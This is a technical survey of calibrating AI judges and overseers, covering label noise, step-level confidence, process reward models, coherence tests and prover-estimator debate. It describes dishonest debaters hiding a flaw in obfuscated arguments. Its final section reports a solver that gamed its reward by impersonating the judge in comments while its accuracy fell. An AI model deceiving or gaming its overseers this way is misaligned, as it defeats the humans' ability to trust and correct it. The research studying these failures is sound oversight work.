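A well-trained judge still needs labels from cases like those it will face. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) calibrated their company's judge on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then tested it on a new model's answers while that model trained on mathematics problems. The judge's ECE was 0.074, about half that of a second judge, which was built on the same underlying model and took its credences from token probabilities. But on problems that the new model mostly failed before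 training, the first judge's average credence was 0.28, and only 17% of the answers were right.

### Where the labels come from

Every method here needs a way to decide which answers were right. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses four kinds of checker: an exact match with a reference answer, a program that recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions, a set of tests for code, and a small language model that is given the reference answer and replies "YES" or "NO". Where no reference exists, developers may use a stronger model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains its judges on labels from a single "gold-standard" judge. For synthetic data, Antunes and colleagues instead start with the labels. Their software sets the facts of a fictitious legal document, derives the labels from those facts, and only then generates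 the text.

If the labels contain random errors, a proper score teaches the overseer to predict the labels, errors included. With a share $e$ of labels flipped at random, the best report becomes

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)\,e$$

When 10% of labels are flipped, a true probability of 0.99 becomes 0.892 and a true probability of 0.01 becomes 0.108. The order of the probabilities doesn't change, so the overseer can still rank cases. But an overseer trained on these labels won't learn to report a 1% risk, however many examples it sees. A developer who knows the error rate can calculate the true probabilities from the distorted ones.

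Errors that follow a pattern do more damage because they can change the ranking. In a HotpotQA example from Tan and colleagues, the model answered both "W. Chump & Sons" and "W. Chump & Sons Limited", two names for the same company. A checker that requires an exact match would mark one of them wrong, and the model would learn to give a correct answer low confidence because of its wording. Their checker accepts answers that share enough words with the reference, which fixes this case but could also pass a wrong answer that differs from the right one by a single word. Similarly, if a language model supplies the labels and overrates polished writing, a judge trained on those labels will confidently overrate it too, and will look well calibrated on any test that uses the same labels.

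Developers have several partial defenses against grading errors. Damani and colleagues found that checker errors could make mathematics training unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which programs can check almost perfectly. Antunes and colleagues train on the sum of the logarithmic and Brier scores because, they argue, the Brier part is bounded and keeps a few mislabelled examples from dominating. The logarithmic part is still unbounded, so this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* had two more judges, from different model families, regrade the answers in its tests outside the training subjects. Disagreement between judges can reveal one judge's bias, but not a bias that all three share.

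## Probabilities for the intermediate claims in an argument

An overseer that reviews a long proof or research report can give a credence to each intermediate claim as well as to the conclusion. With only a single credence for the conclusion, a human reviewer wouldn't know which page to check. That credence is also hard to get right, because an error can enter at any step and later steps may depend on it. According to *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026), step-level confidence raised models' success at correcting their own mistakes by up to 13.5%, compared with feedback on the answer as a whole.

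### From twenty steps to one argument

Suppose an argument has twenty steps, and the overseer gives each one a 0.97 chance of being sound. The chance that all twenty are sound depends on how correlated the errors in different steps are.

| How errors occur | Chance that every step is sound |
|---|---|
| Never more than one error per argument | $1 - 20 \times 0.03 = 0.40$ |
| Independently | $0.97^{20} = 0.54$ |
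| Always in all twenty steps at once | $0.97$ |

Errors would coincide if every step used the same definition and the only possible mistake was to misread it. A yes/no overseer would call each step valid in all three cases. Someone who reads twenty "valid" verdicts will probably conclude that the argument is valid, even though it would fail almost half the time if the errors were independent. The danger is greater if someone has built the argument so that no one can find the flawed step.

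The twenty credences don't settle the matter alone, since they are the same in every row. The overseer also has to account for dependence. It can do this by answering a slightly different question at each step: if all the earlier steps are sound, how likely is this one to be sound? Multiplying the answers gives the chance for the whole argument, with no assumption of independence:

$$P(\text{all sound}) = \prod_{k=1}^{20} P(\text{step } k \text{ sound} \mid \text{steps } 1 \text{ to } k-1 \text{ sound})$$

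In the example of the misread definition, the credence for the first step is 0.97 and the other nineteen are 1, so the product is 0.97.

Real errors seem to fall between these cases. Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, trained a small Llama model to answer series of questions about a text, taken from a dataset called CoQA. The model answered 81.2% of the questions correctly, but only 16.1% of conversations had no errors. The average conversation has 13.5 questions, so independent errors would leave about 6% of conversations of that length free of errors, and fully coinciding errors would leave 81%. The errors therefore clustered, but the result was much closer to independence. (Some of the apparent clustering comes from differences in length, since short conversations are much easier to get through without a mistake.)

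Mavi and colleagues also compared scoring a whole response with scoring its steps. Their step-level rule flags a response if any step looks doubtful, so it judges the response by its least certain step. This can work well for finding errors, but the lowest credence is only an upper limit on the chance that every step is sound. In the twenty-step example, the lowest credence would be 0.97 in all three rows.

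For the best scorer, a Llama model trained to predict errors, scoring step by step raised AUROC from 0.689 to 0.952 on CoQA and from 0.843 to 0.907 on school mathematics problems. For GPT-4.1-mini, which had no such training, AUROC on the mathematics problems fell from 0.880 to 0.670. Splitting up an argument therefore doesn't always help, and a capable judge may need the later steps to recognize a mistake in an earlier one.

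A flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion, so the conclusion in the example could be more likely than 0.54, which is the chance that the argument is sound. In 60 of 879 mathematics problems, the model reached the right answer through flawed steps. In one, it made up the ages of two people, which didn't affect the answer because the question only needed their sum. An overseer that judges only final answers would miss these cases. The trained scorer caught 60% of them when it scored each step and 37% when it scored the whole response.

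### Process reward models

A process reward model (PRM) scores the steps of a solution, either to reward a policy during training or to choose which partial solutions to continue. A score can mean either the probability that the step is correct (its soundness) or the probability that a model continuing from that step will reach the right final answer (its success rate). A correct opening step on a very hard problem might have a soundness of 0.99 and a success rate of 0.05. A slip that the model usually corrects later has a soundness of 0 but may have a success rate of 0.7.

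An overseer checking an argument needs soundness, but success rates are much cheaper to label. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes the usual method, in which software samples $N$ continuations from a partial solution and counts the $K$ that reach the known answer. The PRM then trains on the target $K/N$ with the loss

$$-\frac{K}{N}\ln p - \left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)\ln(1-p)$$

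No one has to read the step, but with only eight continuations and a true success rate of 0.5, the target is typically off by about 0.18. The loss is the logarithmic score averaged over the continuations, so its expected value is still lowest at the true rate, and the noise averages out over enough examples. With less data, the process reward model may fit the noise.

A success rate also depends on which model continues the solution. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) tested a leading small PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on partial solutions by six models. It estimated the true success rates by sampling continuations, then retrained the PRM's final layer on 500 other problems. The table gives the ECE before and after retraining for three of the six models. MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and AIME is a harder competition.

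| Model writing the solution | MATH500 | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.236 → 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.098 → 0.086 | 0.355 → 0.098 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.110 → 0.086 | 0.508 → 0.069 |

Before retraining, nearly all of the error was overestimation, which made up 92% of the squared error for Llama on MATH500. Park and colleagues measured this with a version of the Brier score that counts only scores above the true success rate. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses the same measure. The PRM receives no information about which model will finish the solution, so a single score can't be right for both a weak model and a strong one. Llama solves only 0.4% of AIME problems, so a constant prediction near zero would do about as well as the 0.004 in the table.

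These errors matter when the scores determine how many attempts a model makes at a problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a 99% chance of at least one success takes $\ln 0.01 / \ln(1-p)$ attempts, rounded up, which is 2 attempts at $p = 0.9$ and 44 at $p = 0.1$. When Park and colleagues set the number of attempts this way with the original PRM, Llama got about one attempt per MATH500 problem and solved 22.8% of them. With cautious estimates from the retrained PRM, Llama solved 46.2% using 64% of the attempts it would have made at the maximum of 64 per problem. It solved 47.6% when it always used all 64.

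### Calibration on the soundness of steps

ProcessBench, a benchmark of 3,400 mathematical solutions written by models, measures soundness more directly because human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution. Agnihotri and Kapoor used its 16,548 labelled steps to test their company's typed decision model. For each step, they showed the model the solution only up to that step and asked whether the step was correct. For comparison, they read token probabilities from the underlying language model and ran the PRM that Park and colleagues had tested.

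| Judge | AUROC | ECE without labels | ECE after calibration | Brier after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model, 27B | 0.972 | 0.073 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Token probabilities, same underlying model | 0.940 | 0.211 | 0.015 | 0.058 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.954 | not reported | 0.012 | 0.051 |

After calibration on 100 labelled solutions, the three judges had almost the same ECE, but they still differed in how well they ranked steps. The decision model ranked them best despite having no training on step labels, though it is also much larger than the PRM.

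An ECE of 0.011 is excellent for single steps, but multiplying the credences across steps magnifies the error. If the overseer assigns 0.97 to each of twenty steps, the product is 0.54. The argument's true chance of being sound is 0.68 if each step's true chance is 0.981, and 0.43 if it is 0.959. Errors in both directions partly cancel, but a consistent bias of one percentage point is enough to make the product unreliable.

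Agnihotri and Kapoor also checked, without asking people, whether flagged steps are real mistakes. They took 800 failed solutions by a small model, had the judge pick the first wrong step in each, and let the small model finish each solution from just before that step and from just after it. The small model recovered 13.3% of the time from before the step and 6.9% from after. For randomly chosen steps, the rates were 9.1% and 9.7%, so the judge was picking steps that did damage.

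### Confidence for each sentence

Most long answers aren't divided into numbered steps, but a model can still rate them sentence by sentence. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow every sentence of a factual answer with a confidence score from 0 to 10. In one test, the model rated the sentences of a finished text, which is close to an overseer's job.

The labels came from a fact-checking model, which compared each sentence with Wikipedia pages or search results and gave it a factuality score $f$ between 0 and 1. With the confidence $c$ rescaled to the same range, the reward is a logarithmic score averaged over the sentences:

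$$1 + \frac{f\ln c + (1-f)\ln(1-c)}{R_{\max}}$$

The constant $R_{\max}$ only sets the scale of the reward. The expected reward is highest when $c$ equals the expected value of $f$. If the checker gives only 0 or 1, this expected value is a credence. But the checker, which is another model, can also give a sentence partial credit, so strictly the model learns to predict the checker's score.

The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on fixed texts. Each cell shows three metrics: the Brier score, a version of ECE for graded labels, and the rank correlation between confidence and factuality. LUQ is an older method that measures agreement among several sampled answers.

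| Method | WildHallu | Bios | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0.108, 0.060, 0.09 | 0.209, 0.241, 0.01 | 0.217, 0.237, 0.05 |
| LUQ | 0.145, 0.215, 0.57 | 0.200, 0.295, 0.64 | 0.167, 0.232, 0.63 |
| LoVeC, trained with GRPO | 0.057, 0.025, 0.57 | 0.085, 0.042, 0.65 | 0.113, 0.062, 0.63 |

LoVeC was trained only on WildHallu, a set of topics from real chatbot conversations, so its good results on biographies (Bios) and PopQA show that the skill transfers. It ranked sentences about as well as LUQ did, so its improvement over LUQ is almost entirely in calibration and speed. It was about 20 times faster because it doesn't need repeated samples.

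GPT-4o checked the facts for the tests, but a copy of the trained model checked them in the GRPO runs. A model can often check a claim against a document even when it couldn't have recalled the answer, so the labels still contained new information. When the model also writes the text, it could raise its reward by sticking to obvious statements. Zhang and colleagues added a reward for informative answers and found no loss of length or accuracy.

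### RL-ARC and confidence in the reasoning

*RL-ARC*, from October 2026, trains a model to state two numbers, a confidence $c_a$ in its answer and a confidence $c_r$ in the reasoning behind it. The reward starts from RLCR's correctness reward with a Brier penalty on $c_a$, and then subtracts

$$\begin{cases} 0.4\,(c_a - c_r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0.15\,c_r^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

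A model loses reward if it assigns a high probability to a correct answer but a low probability to the reasoning behind it, or if it assigns a high probability to the reasoning behind a wrong answer.

During training, no one checks the reasoning itself. Both penalties depend only on whether the final answer is right, and this limits what $c_r$ can mean. If the answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, setting the derivatives of the expected reward to zero gives a best $c_a$ of about 0.67 and a best $c_r$ of about 0.58. So the reward favors slight underconfidence in the answer, and the ideal $c_r$ is just another function of the answer's chance of being right. A flawed argument with a lucky answer earns as much as a sound one. (Deliberate errors still don't pay, because the best expected reward is 0.7 × 0.67, or 0.47, and a deliberate error earns at most zero.)

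*RL-ARC* reports these averages for Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 30,000 mathematics problems and tested on six mathematics datasets and six others:

| Training | Mathematics: accuracy, ECE | Other subjects: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 56.9%, 0.40 | 47.6%, 0.50 |
| RLCR | 54.8%, 0.22 | 46.0%, 0.20 |
| RL-ARC | 56.5%, 0.18 | 47.3%, 0.16 |

RL-ARC recovered most of the accuracy that RLCR lost and had a lower ECE. But on the other subjects its AUROC was 0.54, the same as RLCR's and barely above chance. In a control experiment, randomly shuffling RL-ARC's confidences among the questions raised its ECE only to 0.19 on both groups of datasets. So on mathematics, most of the improvement in ECE over RLCR came from a better overall distribution of confidences, and little came from giving lower confidence to wrong answers. RL-ARC's caution also worsened its calibration on easy problems.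 On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model was right 89% of the time but had an ECE of 0.25, compared with 0.10 for training on correctness only.

After training, the reasoning confidence was also better calibrated, as measured against a language model's judgments of whether each piece of reasoning supported the right answer. This is weak evidence about individual steps, because reasoning that supports the right answer usually ends in it and, according to the paper, the judge makes mistakes.

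### Coherence as a test without labels

Labels for steps are hard to get, and for new research they may not exist. Coherence, the agreement of probabilities across logically related claims, gives a partial check that needs no labels. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to 1, and a claim can't be more probable than something that follows from it. Suppose an overseer gives 0.7 to "the lemma is correct" and 0.6 to "the lemma is not correct". These sum to 1.3, so a tester who knows nothing about the lemma can tell that at least one is wrong. Someone who paid these prices for two tickets, each paying 1 if its claim is true, would spend 1.30 and get back 1, losing 0.30 whether or not the lemma is correct.

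*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, September 2026) presents a battery of such tests. It has 160 items, each with three possible labels, only one of which applies. In 100 items, the system decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it decides whether passages from a medical paper support answering a research question with yes, no or maybe. For each label, the system answers whether the label applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. A final multiple-choice question brings the total to ten questions per item. The full battery contains 480 pairs of a statement and its negation.

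Li and colleagues compared Jev, the typed decision model, with two readouts of Qwen3.8-27B. A violation is the distance between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities in a pair.

| | Jev | Qwen, token probabilities | Qwen, written probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean violation | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.055–0.072 | 0.270–0.316 | 0.098–0.148 |
| Average sum of the pair | 1.054 | 0.736 | 1.054 |
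| Pairs off by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| "Yes" to both | 31 pairs | 4 pairs | 47 pairs |
| "No" to both | 1 pair | 196 pairs | 10 pairs |

With token probabilities, Qwen gave "the label is entailment" an average of 0.11 and "the label is not entailment" an average of 0.42, which sum to 0.53 instead of 1. Its written probabilities erred in the opposite direction, summing to more than 1, so much of the incoherence comes from how the probabilities are obtained and not from one underlying opinion. Qwen's written probabilities were incoherent less often than Jev's, but by a larger margin when they were.

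Jev's advantage over the token probabilities holds even when the two systems are similarly confident. A system that answers near 0 or 1 has little room for violations, so Li and colleagues also looked at the 253 pairs where both systems gave the original statement similar probabilities. The violations there were 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen. Random variation between repeated calls would produce a violation of only about 0.013 for Jev, so noise alone does not explain its incoherence. Jev's violations averaged 0.142 when its probability was within 0.2 of 0.5, where an overseer's credences matter most, and 0.018 when it was at least 0.4 away.

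Jev did worse on some of the other tests. When it was asked about the three labels one at a time, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Qwen's token probabilities added up to 0.71. Jev's yes/no and multiple-choice probabilities for the same label differed by 0.091 on average, compared with 0.131 for Qwen. An overseer that uses yes/no questions for some steps and multiple choice for others therefore shouldn't combine the probabilities as if they were on the same scale.

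Wording may account for some of these results. "Not X" and "either Y or Z" describe the same event in this battery, yet Jev's probabilities for them differed by 0.060, about as much as its average violation for negation. Qwen was also the only language model tested, and it ran without reasoning. Li and colleagues cite a separate study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation summed to almost exactly 1.

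Coherent probabilities can still be useless or wrong. Li and colleagues point out that a system could pass every test by giving 1/3 to each label and 2/3 to each negation, whatever the text says. An overseer that assigns probability 1 to a false lemma and 0 to its negation also passes. A developer can force agreement by computing the negation's probability as one minus the original, but this adds no knowledge. A failed coherence test therefore proves that something is wrong, but an overseer that passes still needs to be checked for accuracy. In this battery, the label with the highest yes/no probability matched the reference label on 63.8% of items for Jev and 56.3% for Qwen's token probabilities.

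### Probabilities for claims that logic already settles

An overseer that can't calculate whether $2^{61}-1$ is prime might give a probability of 0.6 that it is, even though the answer is already settled, unlike whether it will rain tomorrow. This probability is incoherent under the ordinary axioms of probability, which require every logical truth to have probability 1 and every contradiction to have probability 0. No overseer can work out every consequence of what it knows, so none can be fully coherent about mathematics.

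The number can still be useful, since an overseer's credences can be calibrated over many such claims, and a proper scoring rule works as usual once someone does the calculations. It is harder to say what credence an overseer with limited time should have, and which relations between claims it should respect before it has proofs.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) gives one answer, using an imaginary market. A program sets prices for mathematical statements and revises them every day, while a slower process keeps proving theorems. A share in a statement is worth 1 if the statement is true. The program is a logical inductor if no trader using an efficient algorithm can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose that a tenth of the digits of π are 7, and that no efficient method can predict particular digits far along the sequence. If the price of "this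 digit is 7" stayed at 0.3 for such digits, a trader could make unlimited profits by repeatedly selling shares. The prices must therefore approach 0.1, even though each digit is already fixed. The paper also proves that the prices become coherent in the limit, and gives an algorithm that meets the condition. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and its long-run guarantees can't establish whether 0.97 is a reasonable credence for step 12 of a particular proof.

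*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from arguments instead of trades. It describes a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a statement and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. The estimator treats two events as independent until an argument gives a reason not to. For example, a random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$, so if $x$ and $x+2$ were independently prime, there would be about $N/(\ln N)^2$ pairs of primes that differ by 2. Noticing that $x+2$ must be odd whenever $x$ is an odd prime changes the estimate, and all the known corrections together raise it by about 30%.

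The same default can fail completely. The only consecutive numbers that are both prime are 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. But the default again predicts about $N/(\ln N)^2$ prime pairs $x$ and $x+1$, and therefore infinitely many with probability 1. Christiano and colleagues conclude that these probabilities leave out the risk that someone will later notice a connection. They don't require the estimates to be calibrated.

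Probabilities for intermediate claims require a coherence that limited reasoners might achieve. Estimates must add up correctly, agree with any proof among the arguments, and stay the same when someone repeats an argument or adds an irrelevant one. Christiano and colleagues listed six such properties and knew of no estimator that had them all. They did not require every new argument to improve the estimate, because even a valid argument can make it worse. That possibility is a problem for an overseer whose arguments come from someone with an interest in the verdict.

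The 0.54 for the twenty-step argument is an estimate of this kind. It is a reasonable default if the overseer knows of no connection between the steps, but the overseer should revise it once it notices that they all use the same definition.

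## Debate in which one side must assign probabilities

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to train models. Two models argue about an answer in front of a judge, which may be a person or a weaker model, and training rewards the debater that wins. To keep the judge's job manageable, one debater splits its claim into smaller ones and the other picks the one it disputes. They repeat this until the judge can settle the claim still in dispute.

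*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The reviewing model says that one function returns a wrong value. The coding model cites a library's documentation, and the reviewing model replies that the documentation describes a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version the program uses, without reading the rest of the code. This works only if an honest debater can find the flaw in a dishonest argument.

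### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics questions. Dishonest debaters could often build a long argument containing a fatal error, and their opponents knew the conclusion was wrong but couldn't identify the faulty step. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, suppose the question is whether a 617-digit number N is prime, and N is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can learn from a quick test that N isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them would take far more computation than either debater has. The dishonest debater claims that N is prime. It divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into ten intervals, chosen so that each seems equally likely to hold a factor, and claims of each interval that it holds none. Exactly one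 of these ten claims is false, and the honest debater can only guess which one. If the guess is right, the dishonest debater divides that interval into ten more. Reaching a single number takes about 308 rounds, so the honest debater has about 1 chance in $10^{308}$ of exposing the lie.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that testing for primes is easy and factoring is hard. But the method works for other subjects. To defend a false statement F, a debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these must be false, and nobody knows which. Splitting each of them the same way gives four claims, one of them false, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, still with only one false.

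Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano drew up two honest arguments for the physics questions, and each had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters' largest disagreement about any final step was a probability of roughly 100% against 96%. A judge who can only call steps true or false would call nearly all of them true in both honest and dishonest arguments.

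They concluded that people can trust a debate only when the argument is short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive several flaws. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists a solution to this problem as one of three things debate needs before it could give an advanced AI the right training objective, along with good human input and a guarantee that training explores enough.

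### A debater that only estimates

In prover-estimator debate, one model (the prover) makes claims and splits them into subclaims, while another (the estimator) only assigns probabilities. The prover then has to show that one of the probabilities is wrong, and in which direction. Under this protocol, the honest side no longer has to find the flaw in an argument.

1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability $p$ that the answer is yes. The prover gets a small starting reward, proportional to the probability that the estimator gave to the prover's answer.
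2. The prover says whether $p$ is too low, too high or about right. It splits the claim into subclaims and gives a rule for combining them, such as "all must be true" or "most must be true".
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. Together with the rule, these imply a new probability $p'$ for the original claim.
4. If the prover said "too low", it receives $p' - p$. If it said "too high", it receives $p - p'$. Either amount can be negative. "About right" earns nothing.
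5. The prover picks one subclaim. The estimator's probability for it becomes the new $p$, and the process repeats from step 2.
6. At the bottom, the judge decides whether the chosen subclaim is true. The prover is paid as in step 4, with 1 or 0 in place of $p'$.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover is like a trader looking for a mispriced share, and the estimator does best by giving probabilities that the prover can't gain from. In steps 1 and 4, the full protocol uses random draws from the estimator's probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves, which leaves the averages unchanged.

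The rewards also grow by a fixed factor each round. An estimator might assign a false probability to the main claim and then more false ones to the subclaims to stay consistent. But eventually it must either contradict itself or have the judge evaluate a claim directly, and because the rewards have grown, it then loses more than it gained from the earlier false probabilities.

### Ten subclaims, one of them false

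In the factoring example, the estimator knows that N isn't prime, so it gives "N is prime" a probability of 0. It gives each of the ten "no factor here" claims a probability of 0.9 and adds that exactly one of them is false. It needs to add this because treating the ten claims as independent would imply a probability of $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, that N is prime. The prover could then collect 0.35, before scaling, for saying that 0 was too low.

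Now the prover has to bet against one of the estimates of 0.9. If it says "too low", it gains 0.1 the nine times out of ten that the claim is true and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. If it says "too high", the gains and losses are reversed and also average to zero. When the estimator gives every subclaim the probability $p$, the prover's best bet earns $|0.9 - p|$ on average, so 0.9 is the only report that leaves the prover with no average gain. Reporting 1 would give it an average gain of 0.1, and reporting 0.5 would give it 0.4.

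A prover that knew where the factor was could win 0.9, but it would have to factor N first. If it picks any other interval and splits it again, it faces estimates that are even closer to the truth. The prover also gets no starting reward, because the estimator gave "prime" a probability of 0. It would have collected that reward in full by truthfully answering "not prime", and the protocol's whole incentive for honesty comes from this difference.

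### What the theorem guarantees

Small errors in the probabilities of subclaims can add up to a large error in the probability of the main claim. A way of splitting the main claim into subclaims is $\rho$-stable if errors of at most $\epsilon$ in the subclaims' probabilities can change the main claim's probability by at most $\rho\epsilon$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to the sensitivity checks in a meta-analysis, where scientists leave out one study at a time and see whether the conclusion changes.

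Suppose nine trials all correctly found that a drug works, and the conclusion needs only five of them to be sound. An estimator may understate its confidence in each trial by 0.1. It lowers confidence in the conclusion most by assigning probability 0.18 to a random set of five trials being unsound together, and 0.82 to all nine being sound. Each trial is then in doubt by 0.1 and the conclusion by 0.18, so $\rho$ is 0.18/0.1 = 1.8. If the conclusion needed all nine trials to be sound, the estimator could assign probability 0.9 to exactly one being unsound, and $\rho$ would be 9.

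The theorem has two halves, for a debate with $d$ splits:

- Completeness: if the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and every split is $\rho$-stable, an honest prover earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, even against an estimator with unlimited computing power.
- Soundness: for any strategy the prover chooses, some estimator that needs only moderately more computation can hold the prover's average reward to about $a/\rho^{d+1}$, where $a$ is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly. This holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable and obfuscated.

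A prover that lies on some questions earns less than an honest one if the estimator has adapted to its strategy. If the prover lacks the necessary knowledge on at most 1% of questions and lacks a stable argument on at most another 1%, then at equilibrium it answers fewer than 5% of all questions incorrectly. Both results concern averages, so a lying prover can still win a particular debate.

This is the July 2026 version of the theorem, which corrects an error in the first preprint's main result. The earlier theorem required errors to shrink at each split, with $\rho$ below 1, and guaranteed an honest prover a reward of about $1/n$ on a question of length $n$. Its stability condition covered only estimators whose probability for each subclaim stays near the truth whatever happens to the others. But an estimator can also assign probability 0.1 to all nine drug trials failing together. The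 doubt about each trial and about the conclusion is then 0.1, so the error doesn't shrink. The corrected proof allows for such correlated doubts by letting errors grow by a factor of $\rho$ at every split, and it lowers the honest prover's guaranteed reward to match.

### True arguments that the protocol rejects

A true argument can fail in this protocol if it depends on every step being right. For example, a prover might present a valid 1,000-step proof in three levels of ten-way splits. An honest estimator gives every claim a probability of 1. A dishonest one says that the theorem is false because exactly one step fails, but that it can't tell which. Its estimates are consistent at every level, so the prover can gain only at the bottom, where the estimator gives each step a probability of 0.999 and the judge says "true". The table shows the prover's total reward.

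| Estimator's report | Rewards double each round | Rewards grow tenfold each round |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.0625 | 0.0001 |
| "One step fails, but I can't tell which" | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The estimator does better by lying if rewards double each round and by being honest if they grow tenfold, but with tenfold growth the honest prover's total reward is only 0.0001. Either way, telling the truth raises a prover's reward so little that ordinary training noise would hide the difference. Three levels of nine-way majority votes would cover 729 trials and still guarantee an honest prover a reward of about 0.095.

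Barnes and Christiano asked how to tell long, fragile, honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Prover-estimator debate lets the estimator defeat both kinds without distinguishing them. This is safe because false claims don't win, but it is a serious limitation for an overseer of mathematical research. Arguments with overlapping support do better. For example, a prover defending a change to a program could supply enough tests that the code probably works even if the estimator doubts each one.

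A prover can also try to make a fragile argument stable by backing every step with several pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. This is safe only if the pieces are independent. If nine drug trials relied on the same contaminated samples, all nine could be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that the protocol doesn't check for independence, so the judge would have to establish it another way.

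### The cost of a good estimator

The estimator has to assign probabilities to every combination of true and false subclaims, since the example with ten intervals shows that a separate probability for each subclaim isn't enough. For $q$ subclaims there are $2^q$ combinations, or 1,024 for ten. The proof's upper limit on the size of the estimator grows even faster, in proportion to $q\,2^{3q}$. The factor $2^{3q}$ is 512 for three subclaims, about 33,000 for five and over a billion for ten. This is a worst case, but it makes the guarantee practical only when each claim is split into a few subclaims.

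The required size also grows with depth, because the estimator's errors must be small compared with the honest prover's reward of $1/\rho^{d+1}$, and the size grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. Each extra split therefore multiplies the limit by at least $\rho^2$, which is about 3 for the majority vote among nine trials and 100 for a ten-step proof that needs every step.

The proof builds the estimator by starting with equal probabilities for all combinations. Whenever some test that uses the prover's own abilities could distinguish the estimates from the truth, the procedure adjusts the estimates to defeat that test. A limited number of adjustments is always enough. Each adjustment requires knowing the right answers, so no one can run the procedure on the questions people would want to use debate for. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would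 find it.

The proof also assumes that the estimator can consult the prover at every step of its computation, so its guarantee doesn't extend to a small, cheap overseer facing a much stronger prover. In practice, developers would probably use copies of the same model for both roles. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover, so that the prover always trains against an estimator that has adapted to its current behavior.

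### Scoring the debaters' probabilities

Barnes and Christiano had already faced the problem of scoring debaters who state probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and an honest debater says 98% while a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time, so training for wins would teach exaggeration. They addressed this by using a proper scoring rule and training debaters to maximize their expected score. Under the logarithmic score, the dishonest debater scores 0.02 more than the honest one when the claim is true and 5.3 less when it is false, which averages to about 0.09 less.

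In the best-known later experiments, the judge gave the probabilities and the debaters only argued. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the mixed results. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. In 2024, Khan and colleagues got good results when only the debaters could read the text the questions were about. Kenton and an earlier team got less consistent results that year without this difference in information.

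Those studies mostly tested whether debate helps a judge pick the right answer, rather than what debaters learn when the judge's confidence is their reward. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, did train the debaters and found that judges became more accurate. But they assigned each debater a side, so it had to defend a wrong answer half the time.

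### Debaters trained on a judge's vote share

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, let the debater choose its own answer. A solver wrote a solution to a difficult mathematics problem, a critic attacked it, and a weaker judge decided whether the final answer was right. One model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both solver and critic. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on each debate. If six favored the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. As in the repeated-sampling readout, each debater's reward estimated the judge's credence in its side.

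In the comparison run, which had no critic, the solver quickly learned to fool the judge by impersonating it in comments. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate run, the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely correlated with the truth as before, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7% on new problems, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

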